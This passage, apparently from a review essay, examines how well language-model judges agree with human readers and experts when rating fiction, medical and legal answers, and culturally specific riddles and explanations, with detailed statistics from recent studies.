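Tacit knowledge is philosophers' term for knowledge that people have but can't put into words. Spangher and colleagues don't claim to have measured it. They ruled out several other explanations for the gap, such as too few criteria or a weak judge, but this doesn't prove that what remains is tacit knowledge. No expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study, and a good expert rubric might capture more. The choices are also imperfect evidence of taste, since a story's votes depend partly on when it appeared,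 and citations reflect attention as well as quality.

Leaving out the remainder, whatever it is, changes which texts a judge picks. Spangher and colleagues compared the top picks of the criteria model and the full model on groups of texts from which people had chosen one. When the models picked different stories, the full model matched the readers' choice 1.5 times as often as the criteria model did. For paper citations, the ratio was 4.4 to 1.

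The two models also ranked 7,236 stories written by language models. The criteria model gave higher ranks to stories with rising action, a satisfying payoff and dialogue, while the full model gave higher ranks to those with rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and a distinctive voice. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria model's top story was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue. The full model's top story was a first-person account with no dialogue. Each model ranked the other's top story about tenth out of 22. Nobody asked people which stories they preferred, so the comparison doesn't establish which model judges stories better. It does suggest that training a chatbot on the criteria alone would encourage more plot and dialogue and less attention to voice.

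### Which readers set the standard

Different audiences reward different qualities in the same kind of text. Spangher and colleagues ranked criteria by how well they predicted a paper's citations, and again by how well they predicted its prizes. The two rankings agreed only moderately (ρ = 0.47). A judge that matched one audience perfectly would still often disagree with the other.

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) looked for such differences in fiction. They combined five datasets in which 101 readers had rated 1,471 stories and film synopses written by people and language models. They scored each text on 17 features, including sentence length, vocabulary, readability, range of themes and changes in emotional tone. For each reader, they trained a small model to predict which of two texts that reader preferred, then recorded which features the model relied on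 most. Sorting the readers by these features produced two groups. Mostly ordinary readers made up the first, which gave more weight to sentence structure, rich vocabulary and readability, while the second, mostly critics and professional writers, gave more weight to themes, rhetorical variety and emotional tone.

This could explain why some studies find that readers like machine-written fiction and others find that they don't. Business students preferred the machine's text in 57.6% of comparisons in one dataset, while experts preferred it in only 2.2% in another. But the students compared a small language model with average writers, and the experts compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 with stories from *The New Yorker*, so the gap in quality was probably much larger for the experts. These models are also several generations old, so neither percentage applies to current machine-written fiction.

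The division of readers into two groups may partly reflect differences between the datasets. Each reader rated texts from only one dataset, and a feature can't predict a reader's preferences if it hardly varies among those texts. The best evidence that readers themselves differ is that ten literature students who all rated stories from the same dataset were spread across both groups.

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) directly tested which readers a model judge's scores match. They first asked 26 professional writers to mark expressions in short passages of fiction as novel or as not fitting their context, then asked GPT-5 to find the same expressions. GPT-5 reached an F1 of about 41 out of 100 for novel expressions and 13.5 for ill-fitting ones, compared with 9.6 and 2.3 for random selection. A score of 100 would require matching every writer's marks, so even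 another professional would fall well short. Still, GPT-5 was much worse at finding ill-fitting expressions than novel ones.

Saakyan and colleagues then had GPT-5 count both kinds of expression in pairs of texts. They checked whether the counts, adjusted for length, predicted which text readers preferred. In the table, p is the probability of seeing a link at least as strong as the one observed if no link existed.

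| GPT-5's count | Three expert writers | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Novel expressions | preferred texts with more (p = 0.014) | tended to prefer texts with more (p = 0.054) |
| Ill-fitting expressions | no clear link (p = 0.832) | preferred texts with fewer (p = 0.020) |

GPT-5's judgments of novelty therefore partly predict the preferences of both groups, though the link for ordinary users just misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. Its judgments of what fits the context matched only the ordinary users' preferences, possibly because GPT-5 flags expressions that ordinary readers find awkward but experts accept or even enjoy. The difference may also arise because the two groups read different texts. The experts compared imitations of famous authors by trained writers with imitations by language models, while the ordinary users compared the output of two chatbots.

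### Using a judge with a rubric

A rubric works best for qualities that a reader can point to in the text, such as whether a joke misdirects the listener or a plot resolves what it sets up. A judge's scores for these qualities have predictive value, and averaged over many texts they can show whether a chatbot's stories are improving in those respects. The scores are much less useful for choosing the better of two competent stories. The criteria model's AUC of 0.665 means it ranks an upvoted story above one with few votes about two times out of three. An ordinary judge with a rubric may do worse, because the criteria model learned from real choices how much each criterion matters to readers, and a judge normally has to estimate this without such data.

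Changing the rubric can make up for some of this. A developer who writes for ordinary readers can have the judge weight readability more heavily, and one who writes for a literary magazine can have it emphasise themes and voice. But a rubric doesn't give the judge knowledge of what a particular community has already read many times, and a rubric made almost no difference on WritingPreferenceBench's pairs.

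A platform with thousands of past choices by its own readers can train a model on them, as Spangher and colleagues did. The choices have to come from the intended readers and involve the kind of text the model will judge. The four reward models on WritingPreferenceBench that scored texts without reasoning were also trained, one of them on mathematics, but their accuracy averaged only 52.7%. Without suitable data, a developer can use a judge to remove the weakest drafts and ask the intended readers to choose among the rest.

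## Judging answers in medicine, law and other expert fields

A judge of medical or legal advice has to agree with specialists, whereas any reader can decide whether they like a story. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. They wrote 25 requests for advice on diet and 25 on mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer in each pair for their own field, and so did ten lay people per field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs twice, once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to act as an expert.

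| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay people | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, with lay people | 76% | 76% |

GPT-4 agreed with lay people much more than with experts. Both groups rated the same pairs, so harder material doesn't explain the gap, though it might explain a similar one in JUDGE-BENCH. Szymanski and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the gap arises because developers tune chatbots mainly on lay people's preferences.

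The expert persona had little effect. GPT-4's figures are all multiples of 4%, which is consistent with 25 questions, so the persona may have gained agreement on just one question in each field. On specific criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, it raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. In dietetics, agreement on which answer was more accurate rose from 56% to 67%. In mental health, agreement on which answer was clearer fell from 70% to 40%. Each of these figures is based on about ten questions, so even the 30-point drop reflects a change on only about three.

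The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. The experts rejected answers they considered harmful, such as one that told a user what condition they probably had from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and repeated details from the answers instead. It also tended to treat the more detailed answer as the clearer one, while the experts preferred short answers that wouldn't overwhelm an anxious client.

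### Ranking answers to real clinical questions

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges, all several generations newer than GPT-4. The study used 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, in June 2026. OpenEvidence and the three general models each answered the questions. In a blind comparison, 149 practising physicians then rated pairs of answers in their own specialty for accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness. The three models judged the same pairs on the same criteria.

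The physicians ranked OpenEvidence first on every criterion. On accuracy, the share of comparisons it won was 24.7 percentage points higher than the share it lost. The difference was −1.5 points for Claude, −2.1 for Gemini and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. The model judges mostly picked OpenEvidence too, but ordered the other three differently.

Feng and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, Kendall's τ. It takes every pair of systems and checks whether two rankings put them in the same order:

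$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs in the same order and $D$ is the number in the opposite order. Four systems form only six pairs, so an average over five criteria is based on 30 orderings. The last column below converts τ back to the number of orderings on which the judge and physicians agreed.

| Judge | Average τ with physicians | Orderings in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
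| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
| Jury of all three models | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |

A judge that correctly puts OpenEvidence first but exactly reverses the other three gets three of the six pairs right, which gives a τ of 0. GPT-5.5 did worse than that because it favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and usefulness, while the physicians ranked them last on every criterion. Combining the models into a jury didn't help, for reasons a later section covers.

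Some disagreement with the physicians was unavoidable, because their own ranking is uncertain. Claude and Gemini differ by only 0.6 points on accuracy, but swapping them lowers a judge's τ on that criterion from 1 to 0.67. The physicians also agreed only modestly with one another. Their weighted κ, which gives partial credit for near misses, was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four criteria and 0.09 on ease of verification. Feng and colleagues describe most of these values as "moderate to high", but they are fair by the usual bands. Two physicians rating the same pair were within one step of each other on the five-point scale 74% to 77% of the time, compared with the 52% expected if they had picked among the five options at random.

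A fairer standard for the judges is how similarly two groups of physicians rank the systems. Feng and colleagues give separate results for physicians with and without an OpenEvidence account, and the two groups agreed on 25 of the 30 orderings (a τ of 0.67), while Gemini matched the physicians on 22. Both groups put OpenEvidence first on every criterion, which accounts for 15 of the orderings, and they agreed on 10 of the other 15. If Gemini also put OpenEvidence first throughout, it matched the physicians on only 7 of those 15, about what guessing would achieve. The study therefore supports using a strong model to find a clear winner, but gives little reason to trust the model's ranking of close competitors.

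OpenEvidence had a large role in a study in which its product ranked first. It supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 1.8% responded, and just over half of those who took part had an OpenEvidence account. The researchers have no affiliation with the company, and their statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which. OpenEvidence's lead may not hold in other tests. On 187 questions from another source, its lead on accuracy shrank to 14.1 points. Feng and colleagues also cite a study with different questions and 12 physicians in which general models beat specialised tools.

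This matters less for the comparison between judges and physicians, since both rated the same answers. But physicians who respond to an OpenEvidence survey may have preferences that other physicians don't share, and a judge would then score lower for not matching them.

The models' verdicts were also more lopsided than the physicians', which Feng and colleagues describe as overconfidence. The study's set-up may explain part of this. The physicians rated Claude and Gemini equally accurate in about 45% of comparisons, while the models were told to reserve ties for "genuinely indistinguishable" answers. The physicians' differing priorities also partly cancel out in the totals, whereas a single model may apply the same priorities throughout.

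### Noticing what an answer leaves out

A judge comparing two answers may see a warning in one that the other lacks, but a judge scoring a single answer has to know which warnings belong there. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, using chatbot answers to patients' questions. They define an answer as incomplete if an omission could lead a patient to make an unsafe decision or delay care. The judges were GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenBioLLM-70B, a model with extra biomedical training. Each used a three-point scale, a five-point scale and a checklist of specific points.

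The reference verdicts came from two datasets. MedExpert has 540 answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Clinicians noted what each answer omitted and how much harm the omission could do, and by their notes, 34% of the answers were incomplete. DeLucia and colleagues also used 1,281 of the 5,000 synthetic health conversations in HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark with criteria written by clinicians. They had GPT-4.1 check a prepared "ideal" answer to each conversation against those criteria, and counted an answer as incomplete if it met fewer than 75% of the criteria. 77% of the ideal answers were incomplete. MedExpert is the better evidence because clinicians assessed its answers themselves.

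The main measure was AUC, here the probability that a judge rates a random complete answer above a random incomplete one. Guessing would score 0.5. The judges scored 0.49 to 0.56 on MedExpert and 0.50 to 0.66 on HealthBench, excluding one set of circular results discussed below. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have to review 90% to 92% of all answers, so the judges would save them almost no work. OpenBioLLM's biomedical training gave it no advantage over Llama.

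Few-shot prompts, which include worked examples, seemed to help a great deal. These are Llama's results on HealthBench with the five-point scale:

| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Recall | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| F1 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.64 |

F1 depends on where a judge draws the line between complete and incomplete, while AUC depends only on how it orders the answers. The few-shot prompts also told the judge to search for omissions and red flags, so it flagged many more answers. When 77% of answers are incomplete, most of the extra flags are bound to be right. A judge that flagged every answer without reading it would have a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 1, which gives

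$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.77\times 1}{0.77+1}=0.87$$

The best non-circular result on HealthBench was 0.83. DeLucia and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model, dataset and scale both with and without examples. The examples raised F1 by 0.26 on average but AUC by only 0.02. They made the judges stricter but not much better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones.

Judges and clinicians also often gave different reasons for the same verdict. When both called an answer incomplete, they cited the same main concern in 24.6% of cases, partly overlapping concerns in 45.2% and entirely different ones in 30.2%. For one answer about exercise during pregnancy, the clinician noted that a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen was missing, while the judge flagged missing advice on when to stop exercising and which conditions make lifting risky. A program that revised the answer using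 only the judge's comments would leave out the clinician's warning.

GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges under test, produced the 24.6% figure by comparing the explanations, guided by a few examples that the researchers had labelled by hand. Nobody measured how often two clinicians name the same omission, and they might both find an answer incomplete but notice different omissions.

When a judge passed an answer that clinicians considered incomplete, its explanation usually did not mention the omission. On the three-point scale, this happened in 77% of such cases, and few-shot prompts cut that to 50%. But the share of cases in which the judge mentioned the omission and dismissed it as unimportant rose by 27 percentage points. The examples apparently helped the judges notice omissions but not assess how dangerous they were. None of the three judges was among the strongest models of 2026, so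 a better model may do better at both.

### Leniency towards overconfident answers

Stronger models have trouble with the related task of recognising when a reply is more confident than the available information allows. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and had four models reply. A reply passed if it acknowledged the missing information, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question. Four LLM judges, two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is a physician, rated the same sample of 50 replies.

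How lenient the models looked depended heavily on which clinician they were compared with. GPT-5.5 passed 84% of the replies, Claude Opus 4.8 80%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 72% and Grok 4.3 66%, while one independent clinician passed 52% and the other 70%. All four models were clearly more lenient than the first clinician. Only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the second, and Grok was slightly stricter than the second.

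The two clinicians agreed with each other at a κ of only 0.47. Grok's κ with the stricter clinician was 0.55, so it may agree with that clinician about as well as the other clinician does, though 50 replies are too few to be sure. Pooling the four judges' verdicts didn't reliably bring them closer to the clinicians'.

The deletions were crude. Of the 33 different messages behind the sample, 24 broke off in the middle of a word, and Afrasyab judged that 14 of the 33 could still be answered. The judges were more lenient on the 28 replies where clinically relevant information really was missing, which is where caution mattered most. Their pass rate on those replies was 29 percentage points higher than the three physicians' majority verdict, compared with 21 points higher on the whole sample.

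Requiring the judges to agree gives only partial protection. All four passed 31 of the replies, but the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of these. Model judges will probably overstate how often a chatbot responds safely to missing information, especially if GPT-5.5 is the only judge.

### Legal reasoning

There is less evidence on law, and it is less direct. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained a program to predict from a case at the European Court of Human Rights whether the Court found a violation. Two automatic methods picked out the passages that best accounted for each prediction. These passages explained the program's behaviour well by the usual automatic tests, but they differed substantially from the reasons legal experts would give. The program could therefore reach the right outcome on grounds a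 lawyer would reject, much as the medical judges called an answer incomplete for reasons the clinician hadn't given.

Namazov and colleagues also had three LLM judges assess whether such passages supported a violation and were enough to establish one. They compared the judges with one expert, who rated 30 sets of passages from ten cases. We can't tell from one expert's ratings how often lawyers would agree with one another. Some disagreement seems likely, because four lawyers worked through twelve pilot decisions, discussing their differences and revising the guidelines, before they settled what it means for a passage to "support" an outcome.

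Legal gold labels can be wrong in ways that only an expert would notice. Namazov and colleagues checked an older dataset with 3,549 training cases labelled "no violation" and found that only 652 belonged in that category. In most of the others, the Court had declared the case inadmissible and never decided whether a violation had occurred. A model judge that correctly separated inadmissible cases from those with no violation would have scored lower against these labels.

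*AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a task closer to judging an expert's work. It pairs 7,351 Chinese first-instance judgments with the decisions on appeal. A model receives the first judgment and any new facts, decides whether the appeal court should uphold or reverse that judgment, and drafts the new one. Qwen3-235B predicted the outcome correctly 61% of the time in a single pass. It reached 67%, the best result, when the researchers split the work into identifying the dispute, finding the relevant law, predicting the outcome and writing the judgment.

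Even 67% may be poor, because the courts upheld 89% of the judgments in the dataset. If the test cases had the same mix, a model that always answered "uphold" would do much better. The drafts resembled the real appeal judgments in wording, with a similarity score of up to 0.88 out of 1, so a model that graded them on how legal they sound would overrate them. Two models trained specifically for Chinese law predicted only 35% and 37% of outcomes correctly. As with OpenBioLLM in medicine, specialist training didn't make up for weaker general ability.

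The two legal studies show opposite failures. In the European cases, the program based its predictions on passages that lawyers wouldn't rely on, and in the Chinese cases, the models wrote convincing judgments but often got the outcome wrong. A model that judges legal answers therefore needs separate tests of its verdicts and its reasons.

### Which tasks produce high agreement

Many medical studies report much better results. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* covers 134 studies published up to February 2026. In the 13 whose correlations it compares, the median correlation between judge and expert scores was 0.69, with a range from 0.40 to 0.94. Median raw agreement was 83% in another comparison of 13 studies, and median κ was 0.78 across ten studies. These comparisons cover only a small part of the literature, and researchers whose judge did badly may be less likely to publish these figures.

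| Task | Judge | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the quality of medical images | GPT-4o | κ = 0.88 |
| Scoring skills tested in clinical examinations | GPT-4 | r = 0.92 |
| Checking 13,290 statements in accounts of hospital stays | not given | 89% |
| Scoring the safety of counselling replies on five subjective qualities | GPT-4o | r = 0.48 |
| Deciding whether a medical term matches a concept exactly, is broader, is narrower or is unrelated | GPT-5.2 | 66% |

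In the first three tasks, the judge has either a detailed scoring scheme or a source against which to check each statement. For counselling replies it has neither, so it must decide what counts as safe support. The age of the model explains little here, since GPT-4o has both a very high and a very low result. The last row shows that fixed answer options aren't enough to make judging reliable. Matching medical terms has only four possible answers, but choosing between "exact" and "broader" can take detailed specialist knowledge.

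HealthBench is the clearest favourable case. It compared model graders with clinicians on whether a reply met a given criterion, and GPT-4.1 did best, with an F1 of 0.79 according to DeLucia and colleagues. The clinicians had already done the hardest part, deciding what a good reply should contain, so GPT-4.1 only had to check whether a reply contained it.

The circular results left out above fit this explanation. When DeLucia and colleagues gave their three judges the clinicians' checklists for HealthBench, AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. GPT-4.1 had used the same checklists to produce the reference verdicts, so these figures measure agreement with GPT-4.1, not directly with clinicians. They show that quite different models largely agree on whether an answer meets a written criterion. On MedExpert, where models had to write the checklists themselves, AUC was only 0.50 to 0.51. The datasets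 differ in other ways too, but much of the difficulty probably lies in knowing what to put on the checklist. A later section covers expert-written rubrics as a remedy.

Even when physicians write the criteria, a language model judge can score some criteria well and others badly. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b to score second opinions that language models had written on difficult published cases. Six physicians rated the same kind of reports from 0 to 3, and the researchers used an automatic search to look for extra instructions that would bring the judge's scores closer to the physicians'. The table gives the average error on cases held back from the search.

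| Criterion | Error with the best starting instructions | Error after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the facts of the case | 1.22 | 0.63 |
| Management of the patient | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Range and ranking of possible diagnoses | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Coherence of the reasoning | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Clinical safety | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Quality of the final conclusion | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The search roughly halved the judge's error on factual agreement but didn't improve its safety scores. The judge did worst on the final conclusion, although this was the only criterion for which it could see the correct diagnosis. Its average error there was 1.67, which is very poor even if part of it is a penalty for scores the judge failed to give, because a judge that gave every report 1.5 could never be off by more than 1.5. The final conclusion score combines clarity, evidence, agreement with the correct diagnosis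 and suitable uncertainty, and physicians may weigh these differently from the judge. The check used at most 30 cases, so the exact values are uncertain.

Bokov and colleagues cite work by Williams and colleagues in which even the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. Agreement also varied widely by criterion in the clinical safety study described in the first section.

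High agreement can also come from a lenient standard or an easy sample. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Matching at least one expert gets easier with every expert added. In another study in the review, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with people when validating medical concepts (κ = 0.78), but κ fell to 0.24 when the researchers had altered the concepts. A developer who tests a judge mostly on sound answers could see the higher agreement and miss the drop. The test sample therefore needs plenty of answers with errors that would harm a patient or lose a case, and experts need to rate each criterion separately.

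## Grading knowledge of particular cultures

Language models graded medical answers best when clinicians had already written down what a good answer should contain. The same may be true of questions about a culture, where a model's training data may include little text by or about the people concerned. If someone who knows the culture supplies the right answer, the model only has to check responses against it, rather than rely on its own knowledge.

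### Riddles with an accepted answer

*CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,191 riddles that 167 native speakers wrote for 62 communities, each defined by a language and a country, such as Spanish speakers in Peru. Every riddle has a short accepted answer. In one German riddle, the solver must name "the German 9/11". To solve it, a model has to read the date in German order, as 9 November, and connect it to *Schicksalstag* ("day of fate"), the German name for that day.

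The best of 28 model set-ups solved 79.4% of the riddles overall, but none solved more than 22% of those from the Lumasaba community in Uganda or the Mongondow community in Indonesia. A model judging answers to those riddles without an answer key would therefore not know the correct solution to most of them.

Nguyen and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the judges the accepted answer. A program first approved every response identical to that answer. Native speakers from 57 communities then scored 68,067 other responses as correct, partly correct, an admission of not knowing, or wrong. Two judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, followed the same guidelines and received the riddle, its community and topic, any hint, and the accepted answer in both the original language and English.

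The judges had this information in all three tests, which differed only in which answers they covered and how many native speakers had scored each answer. The κ values below measure agreement on whether an answer is correct.

| Answers tested | Native speakers per answer | κ, person with person | κ, judge with person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,018 from 19 communities | two | 0.80 | 0.79–0.81 |
| 25,370 from 57 communities | one | not available | 0.83–0.84 |
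| 33,880 without a valid human score | none | not available | not available |

In the first test, each judge agreed with a native speaker about as well as a second native speaker did. The third test could only compare the judges with each other. They agreed closely, but that doesn't show that either was right.

Given the accepted answer, a judge mostly has to compare two short phrases. A judge that has never seen the word *Schicksalstag* can still recognize that "Schicksalstag der Deutschen" means the same thing, and that "9. November" is a date and not a name. Matching letters is not enough, since the program's search for identical answers missed about 47% of the responses that eventually counted as correct.

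Human scores are a less certain standard for the communities where models perform worst. In most of these communities, only one native speaker scored each answer, so there is no measure of how often two Lumasaba speakers, for example, would agree.

### Right answers that differ from the accepted one

A riddle can have a second good answer that its author didn't think of, and recognising it takes knowledge of the culture. Native speakers labelled 12,636 responses as correct and another 8,187 as valid alternatives. Each judge rejected about 5% of the correct responses and 25% to 29% of the valid alternatives. At those rates, valid alternatives would make up more than three-quarters of the responses a judge wrongly rejects, although they are only 39% of the two groups combined.

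The judges made the opposite mistake with wrong answers that resembled the accepted answer. Among the answers that native speakers had rejected, each judge marked as correct about 58% of those worded most like the accepted answer. Both mistakes suggest that the judges rely heavily on resemblance to the accepted answer and have too little knowledge to correct for it.

The judges accepted wrong answers most often when they came from the strongest models, perhaps because those models' wrong answers are more plausible. Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted 24.6% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 19.8% of those from GPT-5.5. Only 9.0% and 6.9%, respectively, were accepted by both judges, so requiring them to agree prevents most of these mistakes. It can't prevent the rest because the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, which a later section examines.

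When the judges disagreed about whether an answer was correct, the two native speakers also disagreed in 27% of cases, 8.4 times the rate for answers on which the judges agreed. Nguyen and colleagues therefore leave such answers to native speakers. They estimate that native speakers would need to grade only 100 to 115 of the 6,090 answers from a new model as strong as the leaders, because the program, existing human scores and the judges would settle the others. However, valid alternative answers that both judges reject would still be marked wrong.

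### Explaining Igbo customs

Judging an explanation is harder than comparing short phrases. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) asked models about the customs of the Igbo, a people of south-eastern Nigeria. One question was how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five parts. The models had to explain the answer in two to four sentences, in English or Igbo.

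A linguist and native Igbo speaker scored each explanation from 0 to 2 on four qualities. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is several generations older than the models that judged the riddles, scored 1,238 of the same explanations. Seven other models wrote these in response to 59 questions.

| Quality | What earns 2 points | Linguist's average | Judge's average | Same score | Weighted κ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
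| Epistemic fidelity | completely accurate and specific to the culture | 0.05 | 0.57 | 60% | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Representational richness | rich, nuanced cultural detail | 0.05 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Linguistic quality | fluent and grammatical | 1.49 | 1.58 | 91% | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Pragmatic proficiency | fully appropriate to the context | 0.77 | 1.56 | 22% | 0.26 | 0.88 |

The judge agreed closely with the linguist about language but hardly at all about content. The two low agreement values for content, one for fidelity and one for richness, aren't independent evidence, though, because the linguist gave each explanation the same score on both. Uzor and colleagues argue that the matching scores are natural, since detail built on a false premise isn't cultural depth.

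κ is also low partly because the linguist so rarely gave any credit. An average of 0.054 for fidelity means that at least 94% of the explanations scored 0. As a simplified example, suppose a person gives credit to 4% of answers, and a judge gives credit to all of those and to 37.5% of the rest. The judge then credits 40% of the answers, and the two agree on 64%. Chance agreement is 0.04 × 0.40 + 0.96 × 0.60 = 0.592, so

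$$\kappa=\frac{0.64-0.592}{1-0.592}=0.12$$

If the person gave credit to half the answers and the judge made errors at the same rates as in the first case, κ would be 0.63. κ differs between the two cases only because the share of good answers differs. In the first case, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the person's is 0.25, so low values like those in the table don't prove that Gemini overlooked the few good explanations.

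But the judge in the example would still be of little use, because nine in ten of the answers it credits are wrong. Gemini had the same problem. The averages and the 60% agreement, which don't depend on how κ works, imply that for at least a third of all the explanations, Gemini gave points for fidelity and the linguist gave none.

Gemini probably lacked the knowledge to check the explanations. The linguist rated only 26% of its own explanations for the same questions fully correct. When the questions came with four possible answers, Gemini chose the right one 97% of the time. The wrong options may have been easy to rule out, but the gap suggests that giving Gemini the correct answer would also help it judge explanations. Uzor and colleagues don't state whether it was given the correct answers when judging.

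Some of the gap between Gemini and the linguist may come from the linguist's strictness. The guidelines required the lower score when in doubt, and no second person scored the explanations, so the study can't separate Gemini's errors from the linguist's habits. Uzor and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to have two people score a sample.

The good result for linguistic quality, a κ of 0.83, doesn't establish that Gemini would notice subtle mistakes in otherwise fluent text. The two smallest models often broke down when the question was in Igbo, in some cases repeating one word more than a hundred times, and a judge needs little Igbo to notice this.

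The same breakdowns probably explain much of the high rank correlation for pragmatic proficiency. Both Gemini and the linguist scored unreadable text lower than readable text, but they disagreed about how appropriate the readable text was. GPT-4o mini's explanations were always fluent, yet the linguist gave them an average of 1.02 for pragmatic proficiency and Gemini gave them 2.00.

### Explanations checked against a stated norm

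A judge can grade explanations much more like people do when it has something to compare them with. Vo and Koyejo (2026), in *CURE*, asked ten models to explain, for example, whether a certain behaviour would be acceptable in a given community. GPT-5 then judged the explanations on four criteria:

- coverage: whether the explanation includes every essential part of the relevant norm
- specificity: whether it reflects the norms of the particular subgroup, such as a religious minority, and not only those of the wider society
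- connotation: whether it interprets a cultural symbol correctly
- coherence: whether it connects the person, the situation and the norm.

In each case GPT-5 received the norm or symbol in question. Vo and Koyejo had three trained annotators score 400 of the explanations. GPT-5's scores correlated with theirs at 0.72 to 0.81, depending on the criterion. GPT-5 agreed with the annotators at κ = 0.79 on whether the answer as a whole was correct, and the annotators agreed with one another at κ = 0.82.

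Most of the remaining disagreement involved fine distinctions. Vo and Koyejo examined 78 explanations on which GPT-5 and the annotators differed widely. In 38% of these cases, the disagreement came from a norm particular to a subgroup, and in 24%, from confusing length with coherence. Adjusting the coherence scores for length raised their correlation with the annotators' scores from 0.75 to 0.81. If Vo and Koyejo measured this improvement on the same explanations in which they found the problem, it may be smaller on new ones.

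These results show that GPT-5 can compare an explanation with a stated norm about as well as trained people can. They don't show that GPT-5 or the annotators could have identified the norms without being given them. The material covers well over a hundred countries, and the three annotators can't have grown up in more than a few of them. If a stated norm were outdated or wrong, GPT-5 and the annotators could agree perfectly while rewarding explanations that members of the community would reject.

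### Ranking stories and scoring them at the right level

A story about everyday life has no accepted answer, and a list of norms covers only some of the ways it can go wrong. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026), models wrote illustrated stories about managing diabetes for five African communities: the Hausa of Nigeria, the Luo and Kikuyu of Kenya, the amaXhosa of South Africa and the Xichangana community of Mozambique. Nineteen members of these communities scored 199 stories from 0 to 100 on how well they fitted local life. Five judges, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6, used the same scale but received no examples from the communities.

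The last column of the table estimates how closely one more member of the community would match the average of the existing raters. If $a$ is the agreement between single raters and $n$ is the number of raters, the expected correlation is

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a+(1-a)/n}}$$

For the two amaXhosa raters, $a$ was 0.63, which gives 0.63 / √(0.63 + 0.37/2) = 0.70. These estimates are probably slightly low, because differences in strictness between raters lower $a$ but don't affect a correlation.

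| Community | Average human score | Judges' averages minus people's | Correlation, judges with people | Correlation, one more person (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo | 65.6 | −6 to +6 | 0.82–0.89 | 0.76 |
| Hausa | 57.4 | +1 to +7 | 0.67–0.80 | 0.87 |
| Kikuyu | 76.2 | −16 to −2 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.72 |
| amaXhosa | 62.8 | −1 to +15 | 0.26–0.40 | 0.70 |
| Xichangana | 24.5 | +36 to +45 | 0.39–0.51 | 0.47 |

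On the Luo stories, all five judges did at least as well as another Luo rater probably would, and their average scores were close to those of human raters. The amaXhosa and Xichangana results show two different ways a judge can fail.

For the Xichangana stories, the judges' scores correlate poorly with people's, but another member of the community would probably do no better. The raters gave nearly all the stories low scores and disagreed about the small differences between them, which left little basis for ranking. The judges' failure was that they scored the stories too high. On the shared scale, the raters' 24.5 means that cultural details are present but generic or poorly integrated, while the judges' averages, in the 60s, mean that most details fit. A publisher using the judges with a pass mark of 50 would release most of the stories, although the community found them inadequate.

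For the amaXhosa stories, the judges' average scores were closer to people's, but they ranked the stories poorly. GPT-5.5's average matched the raters' to the nearest point, but its correlation with them was only 0.28, so it would estimate the overall quality of these stories well but give little help in choosing between them. With only two raters and about 40 stories, any one of these correlations could be off by about 0.3, but all five judges' correlations were well below the estimate for another person.

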